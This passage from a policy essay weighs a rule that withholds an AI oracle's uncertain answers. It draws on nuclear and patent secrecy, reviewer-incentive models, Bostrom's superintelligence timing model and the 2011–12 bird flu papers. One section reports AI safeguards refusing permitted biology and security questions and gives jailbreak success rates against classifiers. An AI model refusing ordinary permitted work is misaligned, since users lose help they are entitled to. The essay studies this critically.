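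Gross also searched the sales catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. About 10 per cent of the new chemical terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups no longer differed significantly.

The orders also kept technical information from spreading, as the government wanted. New technical words from secret patents remained rare in books and in other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. The study measures losses caused by this secrecy but doesn't estimate how many lives it saved, so it cannot show whether the benefits outweighed the losses.

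For a held answer, *V* should include the discoveries other people would build on it. The earlier estimate of 16,800 lives includes only the patients who would take the molecule itself. If its biology also led to treatments for other cancers, the loss would be larger.

### Nuclear ideas that are secret from birth

By the end of 1945, fewer than 800 secrecy orders remained, most of them on nuclear inventions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then introduced a stricter rule for nuclear information. It defined "restricted data" to include all data on making or using atomic weapons, except what the government had cleared for publication. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the law restricts it from the moment someone thinks of it, even if no official has found it dangerous or knows that it exists.

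This is one of the closest legal parallels to a default-withhold rule, and it has affected energy research. In inertial fusion, scientists compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart. They can aim lasers straight at the pellet, or heat the inside of a small metal container so that it fills with X-rays, which compress the pellet. The second method, called indirect drive, shares some physics with the hydrogen bomb.

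In 1972, John Nuckolls and colleagues at a government weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, published the idea of compressing fuel directly with lasers, but the government kept most of the physics of indirect drive secret until December 1993. Private work was also restricted. KMS Fusion, a Michigan company, had to reach an agreement with the Atomic Energy Commission before it could pursue its own designs. In 1974 it produced neutrons by compressing fuel pellets with lasers.

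During the 1980s, German and Japanese physicists openly published work on targets similar to the secret American ones. Meanwhile, the rule kept American scientists who knew the classified designs from discussing them freely, and physicists without clearance could not check them.

It is much harder to say how long secrecy delayed fusion. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility at Livermore used indirect drive to get 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. That was 29 years after most of the physics became public and 13 years after engineers finished building the laser. If secrecy had been the main obstacle, success should have come sooner. Scientists also needed more powerful lasers, better pellets and faster computers. No power station uses inertial fusion, so the public has so far lost some scientific progress to secrecy but probably no electricity.

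The energy device is different because the oracle supplies a complete design. If the design works, engineers would not need decades of further research, and secrecy could be the only thing keeping the electricity from the public. In the United States, a design that revealed how to make a nuclear weapon could be restricted data from the moment the oracle produced it.

### Questions that AI safeguards already block

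AI developers already refuse some legitimate requests because they resemble dangerous ones. Many use classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that such a system cut the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent in an automated test. The system also raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent in ordinary use for a later version.

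These averages can hide a high refusal rate for one profession. If 0.5 per cent of all requests were about biology, and all the extra refusals in the 2025 figure were of those requests, the classifiers would block 76 per cent of them. Developers should therefore publish separate refusal rates for biologists and security researchers.

In June 2026, an anonymous biologist complained in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that the safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist added that a history of interest in biology could plausibly lead the model to refuse everything. The post also accuses Anthropic of already doing similar damage to AI's usefulness in cybersecurity, including defensive work. Safeguards can easily block defenders by mistake, because confirming a flaw in their own software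 may require writing the same attack a criminal would.

Anthropic evidently accepted part of the complaint about biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent that August to reduce false alarms. If users kept asking the same kinds of question, Anthropic had decided it could answer about 85 of every 100 requests it had been blocking.

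The company still barred work with both peaceful and military uses, such as virology and toxicology. Chemists looking for poisonous variants of the oracle's molecule would need help with toxicology, so a safeguard on one AI system could slow the tests that might allow another system's answer to be released.

Sometimes even an investigation cannot establish whether a request is dangerous. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes a user connected to a military research institute who wanted help with a grant application. The project would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can serve legitimate science, and Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers it had flagged meant harm. It closed their accounts because they had combined sensitive research with attempts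 to hide what they were doing, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Anthropic also limited some suspicious accounts to older, less capable models. It did not name the scientists, partly because doing so might have harmed legitimate research.

Refusal rates and complaints don't measure how much people lost. A student whose coursework question is blocked can open a textbook, so *T* is a few minutes. If a vaccine researcher gives up on a project, the loss may be greater than that of thousands of such students combined. To measure these losses, a developer would have to follow up with a sample of blocked users and ask whether they found the answer elsewhere, how long it took, and what they did if they never found it.

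### Bostrom's count of the deaths that delay permits

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom applies this kind of accounting to the question of when people should launch a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities. He points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

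His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If *x* is the chance of failure, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when

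(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent, but that limit depends heavily on the promised gain. If a successful launch extended life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. In a simplified version of his model, 40 remaining years correspond to a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. If the risk of failure starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about nine years. By then the risk has fallen to about 20 per cent, and another year of waiting would do as much harm as good. If research halved the risk every year, the best delay would be about four years. If it removed 1 per cent a year, people should launch immediately, because too many would die while waiting for a small improvement.

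Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A default-withhold rule is a little like that pause, since the oracle already exists and reviewers are testing its answers.

The calculation counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom says so and leaves future generations for later work, but this choice largely determines the result. If everyone who might ever live counts equally, extinction is so much worse than delay that a very long wait can be justified, as he showed in 2003.

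Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects strongly to this limit on whose lives count. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also argues that the model counts people's well-being but ignores most of their preferences. He expects hardly anyone would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk.

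Critics in an online discussion of the paper added that a launch could end in something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Others asked why Bostrom had not given more weight to ordinary medical research, which might extend lives without superintelligence. In the loss estimate, this means that *T* might be shorter than he assumed. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer delay. He also said that he was studying one part of a complicated ethical question and would not endorse concern for existing people alone as a complete view.

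Häggström's point about consent applies especially to the oracle's molecule. In Bostrom's model, everyone alive shares both the risk and the benefit, but a poisoner's victims might gain nothing from the recipe and would never have agreed to its release.

Critics of a default-withhold rule can blame it only for the deaths that the withheld answers would have prevented, not for all 170,000 daily deaths. The middle estimate for the molecule is 16,800 lives over 12 years, or about four expected deaths a day.

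## How the rule tempts reviewers to know less and withhold more

Reviewers have far more to fear from a wrongful release than from a wrongful withholding. If they release a recipe and somebody uses it to poison a city, everyone will know who approved it. Patients whom a withheld answer could have saved will usually never learn that it existed, so they cannot complain. A default-withhold rule makes the problem worse, because it lets reviewers withhold an answer simply by not understanding it.

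### A reviewer with no reason to study

In an invented example, if a reviewer wrongly releases an answer, society loses 100 points and so does she, because she loses her job and her reputation. If she wrongly withholds one, society loses 10 points but she loses only 1, because nobody sees the mistake. She can find out for certain whether an answer is hazardous by studying it, which takes 3 points' worth of her time and effort. Before she studies it, the chance that it is hazardous is 10 per cent.

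If the reviewer releases the answer without studying it, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100, or 10 points, both for society and for her. If she withholds it, the expected loss is 0.9 × 10, or 9 points, for society and 0.9 for her. Withholding is therefore better for both unless someone learns more. Studying the answer would remove the whole loss, because she would then release it if it was harmless and withhold it if it was not. That would save society 9 points, three times the 3 points the study takes, but would save her only 0.9. So she withholds the answer without studying it.

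The best choice changes with the chance of harm.

| Chance that the answer is hazardous | Best for society | Best for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | Release |
| 2% | Release | Withhold |
| 5% | Study | Withhold |
| 10% | Study | Withhold |
| 80% | Withhold | Withhold |

Society does best if the reviewer releases answers with a risk below 3 per cent, studies those between 3 and 70 per cent and withholds the rest. If she chooses for herself, she releases only answers with a risk below about 1 per cent and withholds everything else. She never studies an answer, because a study can never save her as much as 1 point.

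At 5 or 10 per cent, a reviewer is tempted to know less. A panel with the same temptation may not replace a toxicologist who retires, may order fewer tests, or may decide that its job is to assess medicines and not poisons. At 2 per cent, the reviewer already knows enough to release the answer, so she is tempted instead to count more answers as undetermined. If she says that she cannot tell how dangerous an answer is, it is withheld under the rule.

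A loss of expertise and an overly strict standard can look the same from outside. The number of withheld answers will rise if a panel loses its toxicologist, and also if it quietly demands more evidence than the rule requires. Hiring a toxicologist would fix only the first problem.

Knowledge can also put the reviewer at personal risk. Bostrom calls it a "knowing-too-much hazard" when having information makes someone a target. Suppose the reviewer orders tests on the cancer molecule, finds a small chance of a poisonous variant and reasonably releases it. If somebody later makes the poison, investigators will find a report showing that she knew of the risk. She would have avoided both the report and the poisoning if she had withheld the molecule without testing it.

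Withholding one answer can also keep people from learning other things. Amer and colleagues point out that people may need the withheld information to recognise a danger, find a remedy or notice that the policy is faulty. For example, a withheld answer about toxicology might have shown reviewers how to test the next ten molecules.

### Final authority and the incentive to learn

One possible remedy is to give reviewers the final say, so that they know their work will count. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a boss and a subordinate who must choose among projects that look alike until somebody studies them. Each can spend effort on learning which project is best. A boss with the final say picks her favourite project if she has learned which one it is, and otherwise accepts the subordinate's suggestion.

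The subordinate's effort therefore matters only when the boss is uninformed. Let *b* be the value to him of his own favourite project, *E* the chance that the boss becomes informed, and *β* the share of *b* that he gets on average from her favourite. The benefit to him of a slightly higher chance of learning is proportional to

- (1 − *E*)*b* if the boss has the final say
- (1 − *βE*)*b* if he has it

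The second figure is larger whenever the two disagree, because nobody can overrule him once he has learned something. Suppose that *b* is 10, *E* is 50 per cent, *β* is 0.4, and the cost of raising his chance of learning, *e*, grows at a rate of 10*e*. He then reaches a 50 per cent chance of learning under a boss who can overrule him and an 80 per cent chance if he decides alone. (In the full model the boss also studies less when she gives up the final say.)

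This seems to favour reviewers whose decisions are final, but a footnote in the paper describes an exception that fits oracle review better than the main result does. Suppose there is one more project, which the subordinate knows will benefit him reasonably well without any study. Withholding is a project of this kind for a reviewer. If the project is worth 6 to the subordinate, study can gain him at most 4 more, and his chance of learning when he has the final say falls to 40 per cent, which is lower than it was under the boss.

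Aghion and Tirole reply that a good contract would forbid the easy option or let the boss veto it in some circumstances. For reviewers, a conditional veto fits better than a ban. Forbidding them to withhold would abolish the rule, and the case for a ban is weaker here. The easy project in the footnote is bad for the boss, whereas withholding an answer with a 10 per cent chance of harm is better for society than releasing it without knowing whether it is harmful. Under a conditional veto, an oversight body could refuse to accept a hold if the reviewers had no record of trying to settle the question, and send the answer back for study. It should not be able to release the answer itself, because it could then use the veto to bypass the reviewers.

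### Visible and invisible mistakes

Reviewers may also withhold to protect their reputations. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models regulators who want to make good decisions but also want to look competent. In her main example, a regulator can be tough or generous about the prices an electricity company charges. The company, which knows its true costs, publicises the regulator's mistakes when she has been tough and keeps quiet when she has been generous. Able regulators still follow the evidence, but less able ones are sometimes generous against it, because nobody will find out whether a generous decision was right.

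The same reasoning applies to answers if people learn whether released ones were hazardous but never learn this about held ones. Suppose half of reviewers are strong and judge 90 per cent of answers correctly, and the other half are weak and judge 60 per cent correctly. Suppose also that harmless and hazardous answers are equally common, and that observers assume every reviewer follows the evidence. If a released answer proves harmless, observers should raise their estimate of the chance that its reviewer is strong from 50 to 60 per cent. If it proves hazardous, they should lower it to 20 per cent. Observers learn nothing about the reviewer from a hold, so their estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

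A strong reviewer who releases an answer she thinks is harmless can expect observers to put the chance that she is strong at 56 per cent on average, because she is usually right. A weak reviewer who does the same can expect her figure to fall to 44 per cent, so she does better by withholding. But she will not always withhold. If observers thought every weak reviewer did, they would take any release as proof of strength, and weak reviewers would start releasing answers to look strong.

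Leaver found that the bias disappears if observers learn the truth about every decision, and also if they learn it about none. Neither is possible here, since a disastrous release cannot stay secret and nobody can fully test every held answer. Auditing some held answers helps, but in the example auditors would have to establish the truth about roughly 43 per cent of them before a weak reviewer had nothing to gain by hiding. Reviewers who also care about patients would need less auditing.

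Leaver tested her theory on the American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. A commissioner with many years left in office has less reason to worry about her next job, so longer terms should make commissions more willing to open a price review when a company's costs fall. The rival theory, that companies gradually corrupt their regulators, predicts the opposite. Moving from five-year to six-year terms was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the chance of a review where operating costs were lowest, and with no change where they were highest. Each extra year was also associated with electricity prices about 0.07 cents lower per kilowatt-hour, or about $7 a year for a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours. Leaver's own figure is about $20 because it assumes three times as much electricity. The journal version of *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* reports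 the same pattern.

The electricity price study gives drafters a reason to appoint reviewers for long terms, since someone on a two-year contract who hopes for a job elsewhere has more to lose from one visible mistake. However, electricity prices are very different from unknown biology, and a company can prove that its costs rose, whereas a developer usually cannot prove that a held molecule is harmless.

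Drug regulators face the same imbalance. An article from the Cato Institute suggests that companies do not correct it because they rarely protest about a wrongful delay, for fear of antagonising the FDA or alarming investors. The writers oppose much of what the FDA does and offer no figures, but their account would also fit an AI developer whose future answers must go before the same reviewers.

### When strictness makes people study more

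A strict rule can also encourage reviewers to learn more. In *A Theory of Conservatism* (2001), the economist Hao Li studied committees whose members want the same outcome but must each do the work of gathering evidence, so each is tempted to leave it to the others. Li showed that a committee can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to be bound by a stricter standard of evidence than it would want to apply once the evidence was in.

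Suppose that three reviewers share society's losses equally, and an answer has a 5 per cent chance of being hazardous. Releasing it without study has an expected loss of 5 points, or about 1.7 for each reviewer. A reviewer who studies it loses 3 points, so nobody does, and the committee releases the answer. Now suppose a rule forbids release without study. If nobody studies the answer, the committee must withhold it, with an expected loss of 9.5 points, or about 3.2 for each reviewer. One reviewer is now better off studying it and losing 3 points. The total loss falls from 5 points to 3, even though the committee would break its own rule if it could decide again after nobody had studied the answer.

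Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, likewise describe over-caution and delay as partial remedies for committee members' poor incentives. These remedies work only if the members dislike withholding enough to make an effort to avoid it. The career-minded reviewer from the first example would lose 0.95 points by withholding this answer, so the strict rule would just let her do what she already prefers.

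The default-withhold rule comes closest to meeting Li's conditions on the applicant's side, because a strict standard gives doctors a reason to gather evidence, as it does for chemical producers. Reviewers are more likely to behave like Li's committee if some of them also feel the harm of delay. A panel could include a doctor who treats the disease, as long as the other members can refuse to certify.

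### What changed when Washington reversed its rule on doubt

American secrecy law provides a rough test of whether the wording of a default changes how officials behave. Presidents have set the main rules by executive order since 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and they have several times changed what officials should do when in doubt.

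| Year | President | If an official doubts that information needs to be secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Carter | Do not classify it. |
| 1982 | Reagan | Protect it as if it were classified, and decide within 30 days. |
| 1995 | Clinton | If the doubt is significant, do not classify it. |
| 2003 | George W. Bush | The order no longer contains an instruction about doubt. |
| 2009 | Obama | If the doubt is significant, do not classify it. |

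President Reagan's order *National Security Information* came close to a default-withhold rule with a deadline. Newspapers reported it as a presumption that information was secret. The Department of Justice denied this, saying officials only had to protect information in doubt until somebody decided whether to classify it. That difference matters only if somebody does decide, and the clause set no consequence for an official who was still undecided after the 30-day deadline.

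Goodale and Martin (1982), in *Will They Classify Even the Alphabet?*, predicted that officials would use the order to keep almost everything secret. Goodale had been the chief lawyer of the New York Times, which published the article. He and Martin also warned that stamping too many documents would breed contempt for the stamp and encourage leaks. Reviewers of oracle answers face a similar risk, because staff who know that most held answers are harmless may handle the one about the energy device as carelessly as the rest.

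Clinton's order, printed in the Federal Register (1995), reversed the instruction, but official inquiries kept finding too much secrecy. In 1997 a federal commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the government still classified far more than it needed to. In 2006 federal auditors questioned the classification of 29 of 111 documents from Pentagon offices. The same year, the government's Information Security Oversight Office examined a sample of records that agencies had removed from the open shelves of the National Archives. It found that 24 per cent clearly should have stayed public and that another 12 per cent were questionable.

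These findings show that over-classification survived the change, but not whether it became less common. The oversight office's yearly counts help little more, because they rose and fell even while the wording stayed the same. Officials made about 168,000 new decisions to classify information in the 1995 fiscal year, 105,000 in 1996 and 221,000 in 2000. After Obama restored the clause, the count rose from about 183,000 in 2009 to 225,000 in 2010, then fell to 39,000 in 2016. Agencies also came to rely more on guides that settle in advance what is secret. Officials who follow these guides mark tens of millions of documents a year, but the counts don't include those decisions.

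So there is no good evidence that reversing the clause changed behaviour, and the reviewer model can be used to explain why it might not have. Officials still lost as much as before by revealing a real secret, and still usually lost nothing by classifying too much. The clause also depended on officials reporting their own doubts, so one who wanted secrecy could say he was unsure under the 1982 order and sure under the 1995 order. Nobody could take him to court over it either, because the White House order of 2009 states that the clause creates no rights a judge can enforce.

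The 1995 order sets a more useful standard, under which an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do before classifying information. Another person can check that description, unlike a feeling of doubt. Reviewers cannot describe the damage an undetermined answer would do, but they can describe what they do not know about the answer, which tests would resolve that uncertainty, and why they have not run them.

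### Developers push the other way

A developer that expects to earn $50 million from the molecule will object to a hold. It may offer reviewers future jobs, complain to their employer, or persuade them that they understand the molecule better than they actually do.

Persuasion may be the most dangerous of these. In the first example, the reviewer releases an answer if she thinks the chance of harm is below about 1 per cent. Suppose the true chance is 10 per cent, but the developer gives her a clear, confident summary that convinces her it is 0.5 per cent. She releases the answer without studying it, and society loses an expected 10 points. She had been withholding too many answers because she was reluctant to study them, and for the same reason she now releases a dangerous one. A reviewer who withholds answers she knows little about is therefore not reliably cautious, because she is also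 easier to convince.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information. An overloaded boss keeps the right to decide but approves what her subordinates propose. A panel with two weeks to deal with 250 undetermined answers could end up approving what the developer proposes in the same way. Amer and colleagues warn that token human approval is not responsible oversight, and that the people in charge need the information, time and authority to challenge what they see.

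A reviewer who wanted to class more answers as undetermined could ask whether the evidence met a formal standard instead of what it showed. The Cato Institute article accuses the FDA of choosing narrow questions to get the answer it wanted about eteplirsen, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease in boys. In April 2016, the agency's advisers considered evidence from a small study without a proper control group. According to the article, they voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the study was not well controlled. One neurologist who voted against approval said that the drug "definitely works" but that the question "was framed differently".

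But the boys' families were organised and very visible, and they campaigned for the drug. That September a senior FDA official overruled the agency's own reviewers, and the drug went on sale under accelerated approval. Whether it does much good remained in dispute for years. Patients who know about a treatment can evidently make withholding it as uncomfortable for reviewers as releasing it. Nobody would campaign for a molecule that had never left the restricted setting, so for most withheld answers the only strong pressure on reviewers would come from the developer.

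### Signs and remedies

Each of these failures leaves traces that someone outside the panel can look for.

| Failure | Sign | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers stop studying | Holds with no tests behind them | Pay for study from a separate fund |
| The panel loses expertise | It can no longer classify answers it once could | Mix in answers of known status, and hire where it fails |
| Reviewers call too much undetermined | Auditors can settle held answers with ordinary tests | Audit a sample, and charge for unexplained holds |
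| Reviewers believe the developer too easily | The undetermined share falls although nobody has run new tests | Mix in hazardous answers with persuasive explanations |

The share of answers that reviewers call undetermined is easy to track, but it can mislead because it rises both when the reviewers get worse and when the oracle gets better. To tell which has happened, the people running the rule could give the panel 100 answers every year, matched in difficulty to those of earlier years. If reviewers classify 70 of them in one year and 55 three years later, the panel has probably changed, since a drop that large would rarely happen by chance. The share should be safe to publish, but the titles of held answers would not be, because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

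Airports already test screeners with cases of known status, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of ordinary bags. For an oracle, the organisers could use unpublished discoveries that scientists have already tested, rewritten in the oracle's style. Harmless ones would show whether the panel withholds too readily, and hazardous ones with a confident explanation attached would show whether it trusts too readily. If reviewers stop all of 60 planted hazards, the organisers can be 95 per cent confident that they miss no more than about 5 per cent of similar ones. The method cannot test how the panel handles biology that nobody understands, because nobody knows the right answer. The organisers must also make sure that a planted hazard never leaves the restricted setting, even if the panel certifies it.

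Auditors who fully test a random sample of held answers should expect to find most of them harmless. In the tally, even perfect reviewers would find that 96 per cent of their holds were unnecessary. Punishing them for that would be unfair. An auditor should ask whether the reviewers could have determined at the time, with the resources they had, if the answers were dangerous.

A penalty for failing to try can change the reviewer's choice. Suppose auditors examine one held answer in ten and penalize her 27 points if she neither studied it nor recorded a good reason for not doing so. The expected penalty is 2.7 points. At a 10 per cent chance of harm, this raises her expected loss from withholding without study from 0.9 points to 3.6, so she studies the answer instead, at a loss of 3 points. In this example, the penalty leads her to make the best choice for society at every level of risk. The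 penalty could be lost pay or a mark against her when her term comes up for renewal.

A charge can also be too high. If it were 270 points and auditors rejected honest explanations, the reviewer would release an answer with a 25 per cent chance of harm to avoid it. So if no affordable test could settle whether an answer is dangerous, a written account of the missing evidence should exempt her from the charge entirely. She may then write excuses instead of running tests, so the auditors need specialists who can tell whether an affordable test existed.

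Audits work best when they check for conduct that everybody already knows is wrong. Aghion and Tirole note that closer supervision reliably improves behaviour in such cases, such as embezzlement by a manager, but can discourage people whose job is to find something out. Auditors can safely check whether reviewers ran the required toxicity tests, but if they also second-guessed every scientific judgment, reviewers might stop making such judgments. Reviewers may also put their effort where auditors will see it, ordering routine tests instead of spending an hour thinking about how a poisoner would use the recipe.

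A separate fund could encourage study by covering some or all of the reviewer's share. If it covered 2.2 of the 3 points, her share would be 0.8, less than the 0.9 she stands to save at a 10 per cent chance of harm, and she would study the answer without any threat of a charge. If it covered all 3, she would have no reason to turn down a useless study, so somebody else should decide which answers are worth testing. The fund's staff could choose them, including answers that the reviewers would rather not study. They would report their findings to the panel and the auditors at the same time, and would take no part in the decision on release. A chemist who finds that the molecule has no poisonous variant could then say so without being responsible for releasing the answer.

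## What to do with held answers: review dates, partial release and restricted access

When reviewers withhold an answer, they postpone a decision. Someone then has to gather the missing evidence and bring the case back, or the hold becomes permanent through neglect. The table sets out six steps for the cancer molecule case, with invented details.

| Step | For the molecule | What goes wrong without it |
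|---|---|---|
| Record the reason | The reviewers write that they cannot predict late injuries or rule out a poisonous variant. | Nobody can later tell an honest hold from a lazy or self-interested one. |
| Name the evidence that would settle it | A one-year animal study, and tests of the 500 closest variants | The reviewers can answer every good result by asking for another test. |
| Assign someone to seek it | The testing fund pays a named laboratory to do the work. | Everyone waits for someone else, and patients die while nobody learns anything. |
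| Set a review date | 18 months, or sooner if the laboratory finishes early | A busy panel never returns to the case. |
| Hear appeals | The doctors can argue their case before people who did not make the decision. | The reviewers judge their own mistakes. |
| Release, keep or destroy | The hospitals get the recipe if it meets the standard of proof. Otherwise it stays in storage with a new date. | An answer that has passed its tests stays in storage because releasing it is nobody's job. |

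Naming the evidence in advance protects the doctors. If chemists test the 500 variants and find no poison, the reviewers cannot simply ask for 500 more. They may add a test when a result surprises them, but they should have to explain why the original list was not enough.

Appeals are hard to arrange because most of the patients whom the molecule might save don't know it exists. The people running the rule could appoint an advocate for these patients, with access to the restricted setting. A second advocate could speak for possible victims of misuse and appeal against a release before it takes effect.

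Destroying an answer is rarely right. It is irreversible, and it may not remove the danger, because anyone with the same oracle can ask the question again. It makes sense only if tests have shown that the answer is hazardous, nobody needs it for defence, and someone might steal it. The operators should then also block the question. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who destroyed virus stocks after a surprising and possibly dangerous result. If the stories are true, other laboratories got no warning that they might make the same virus by accident.

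### A template for giving reasons

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published in July 2026, proposes a five-part template that a committee must complete and sign before it restricts a research finding. The last column of the table gives a suggested way to adapt each part for an undetermined answer.

| Part | What the committee writes | Version for an undetermined answer |
|---|---|---|
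| Threat | Who could misuse the material, how, and at what scale | What the reviewers do not understand, and the worst realistic use they can imagine |
| Likelihood and harm | How plausible the misuse is and how much harm to expect | The range of probabilities they cannot exclude, and why |
| Milder measures | Whether removing details or controlling access would be enough | The same |
| Level of disclosure | Public, public with details removed, shared with vetted people, or delayed | The same |
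| Re-evaluation | A date or condition for considering wider release | The date, the test that would settle the question, and who is running it |

A restriction can be refused because a part of the template is missing, so people who want secrecy carry some of the burden of proof and can lose by failing to describe the danger. For an undetermined answer, the original template would put nearly all of the burden on them. Most of the first two parts would be blank, so the restriction on the molecule would fail, and the default-withhold rule would in effect become a default-release rule.

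Under the adapted version, the doctors still have to show that the molecule is safe, but the reviewers have to state what they don't know and how someone is trying to find out. If the reviewers leave part of the form blank, the case should go to a new panel while the answer stays held, so that a missed entry doesn't release a weapon.

The committee also publishes a log entry with the level of disclosure, the re-evaluation date, the categories of material withheld and the names of the members who signed. Named reviewers have something to lose from a careless hold, which would otherwise have almost no consequences for them. For an oracle's answer, the published category would have to be as broad as "medicine". Lewis and colleagues warn that a late public argument over whether to release something also shows bad actors which methods experts consider dangerous.

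Anyone can appeal a restriction by arguing that it is too broad, lacks support or has outlasted its re-evaluation date, or that the committee was not independent enough. A new committee hears the appeal, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision. A default-withhold rule that lets each member veto release needs an entirely new panel for appeals, because one returning member could block release again.

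The template is so far only a proposal. The paper did test its separate scoring system for research practices, on eight published papers.

### When the review date passes without a finding

Suppose that tests settle 150 of the tally's 250 held answers by their review dates. If the tests settle the same share of harmless and hazardous answers, 96 harmless and 4 hazardous ones remain. Drafters can choose among three rules for these 100.

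Under automatic release, all 100 answers go out even though nobody has learned more about them. Each has a 4 per cent chance of being hazardous, which is 40 times the break-even probability for an answer that could save 1 million lives or kill 1 billion people. A developer could also get an answer released by delaying the tests until the date passed.

American secrecy law automatically declassifies most historical records after 25 years, even if no official has reviewed them. This suits military plans and diplomatic cables, whose secrets usually go out of date. Agencies can exempt some kinds of information, including anything that would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. A poisonous molecule will be just as poisonous in 25 years, and Lewis and colleagues point out that information can even become more hazardous with time, for example if the technique needed to misuse it gets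 much cheaper.

If holds renew automatically, all 100 answers stay held. This prevents the release of the 4 hazardous ones, but the 96 harmless ones may never be released either, and reviewers can avoid making a decision by doing nothing.

The third rule is to send overdue cases to a higher body that must give reasons for its decision. It could renew the hold, order and pay for a test, or send the case to a new panel that applies the same standard of proof. It should not release an answer itself, since a developer could then bypass the reviewers by waiting for the date to pass. This is the best of the three rules for undetermined answers, because delay neither releases the answer nor closes the case.

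It also takes the most work. If the higher body spent two days on each of the 100 cases, it would need 200 working days a year. The body might save time by copying the old reasons, so each renewal should state what anyone has learned since the last one. It could start with the answers whose loss estimates are highest. If it misses its own deadline, the answer should stay held, but the testing fund should automatically pay for the test the reviewers named.

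### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1, a bird flu virus, rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The virologist Peter Palese argued that the true death rate was lower, because the count left out infected people who had no symptoms.

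The virus did not spread easily from person to person. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board had no legal power over publication, as Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies*. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it voted unanimously in December 2011 against publishing either paper in full. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, said in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) that the board wanted the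 journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the experiments. The board also wanted the authors to explain the work's benefits and their safety precautions. The government promised to set up secure access to the details for people with a legitimate need.

In Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, some scientists said partial publication could hamper research on defending people against a pandemic, while others thought the board had acted too late. Laura Kahn, a security expert at Princeton University, said the time to act was when researchers applied for funding. John Steinbruner of the University of Maryland complained that no system existed for giving the details to vetted readers, although his group had told the board years earlier that the government would need one. The editors of both journals were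 waiting to hear how genuine researchers would get the missing information.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues paused this kind of research for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted about a year. The World Health Organization held a meeting on the papers in February. According to BioMed Central's *Transmissible H5N1 if they publish will we perish* (2012), participants doubted that "need to know" access would work and preferred to publish the papers in full after a delay. Paul Keim, the board's chairman, still defended removing the details.

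When the board met again on 29 and 30 March, it had revised versions of both papers, unpublished information about how the virus was spreading and evolving in nature, and a classified security briefing. Yong (2012), in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, reports that the revised papers contained no new data, but Fouchier's now made clear that his airborne virus did not kill the ferrets it infected. Fouchier said board members had misunderstood how lethal the virus was. Keim suspected the board would have voted against the original versions even with the other new evidence.

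This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The majority thought that neither paper would let someone make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne among mammals, and that the mutations might help health officials recognise dangerous strains. The minority thought that someone could soon misuse Fouchier's paper, because his virus seemed as harmful as its parent strain. They also doubted that existing surveillance could detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

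The board may have changed its advice partly because nobody could carry out the original plan. Kenneth Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good way to pass on the details internationally and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

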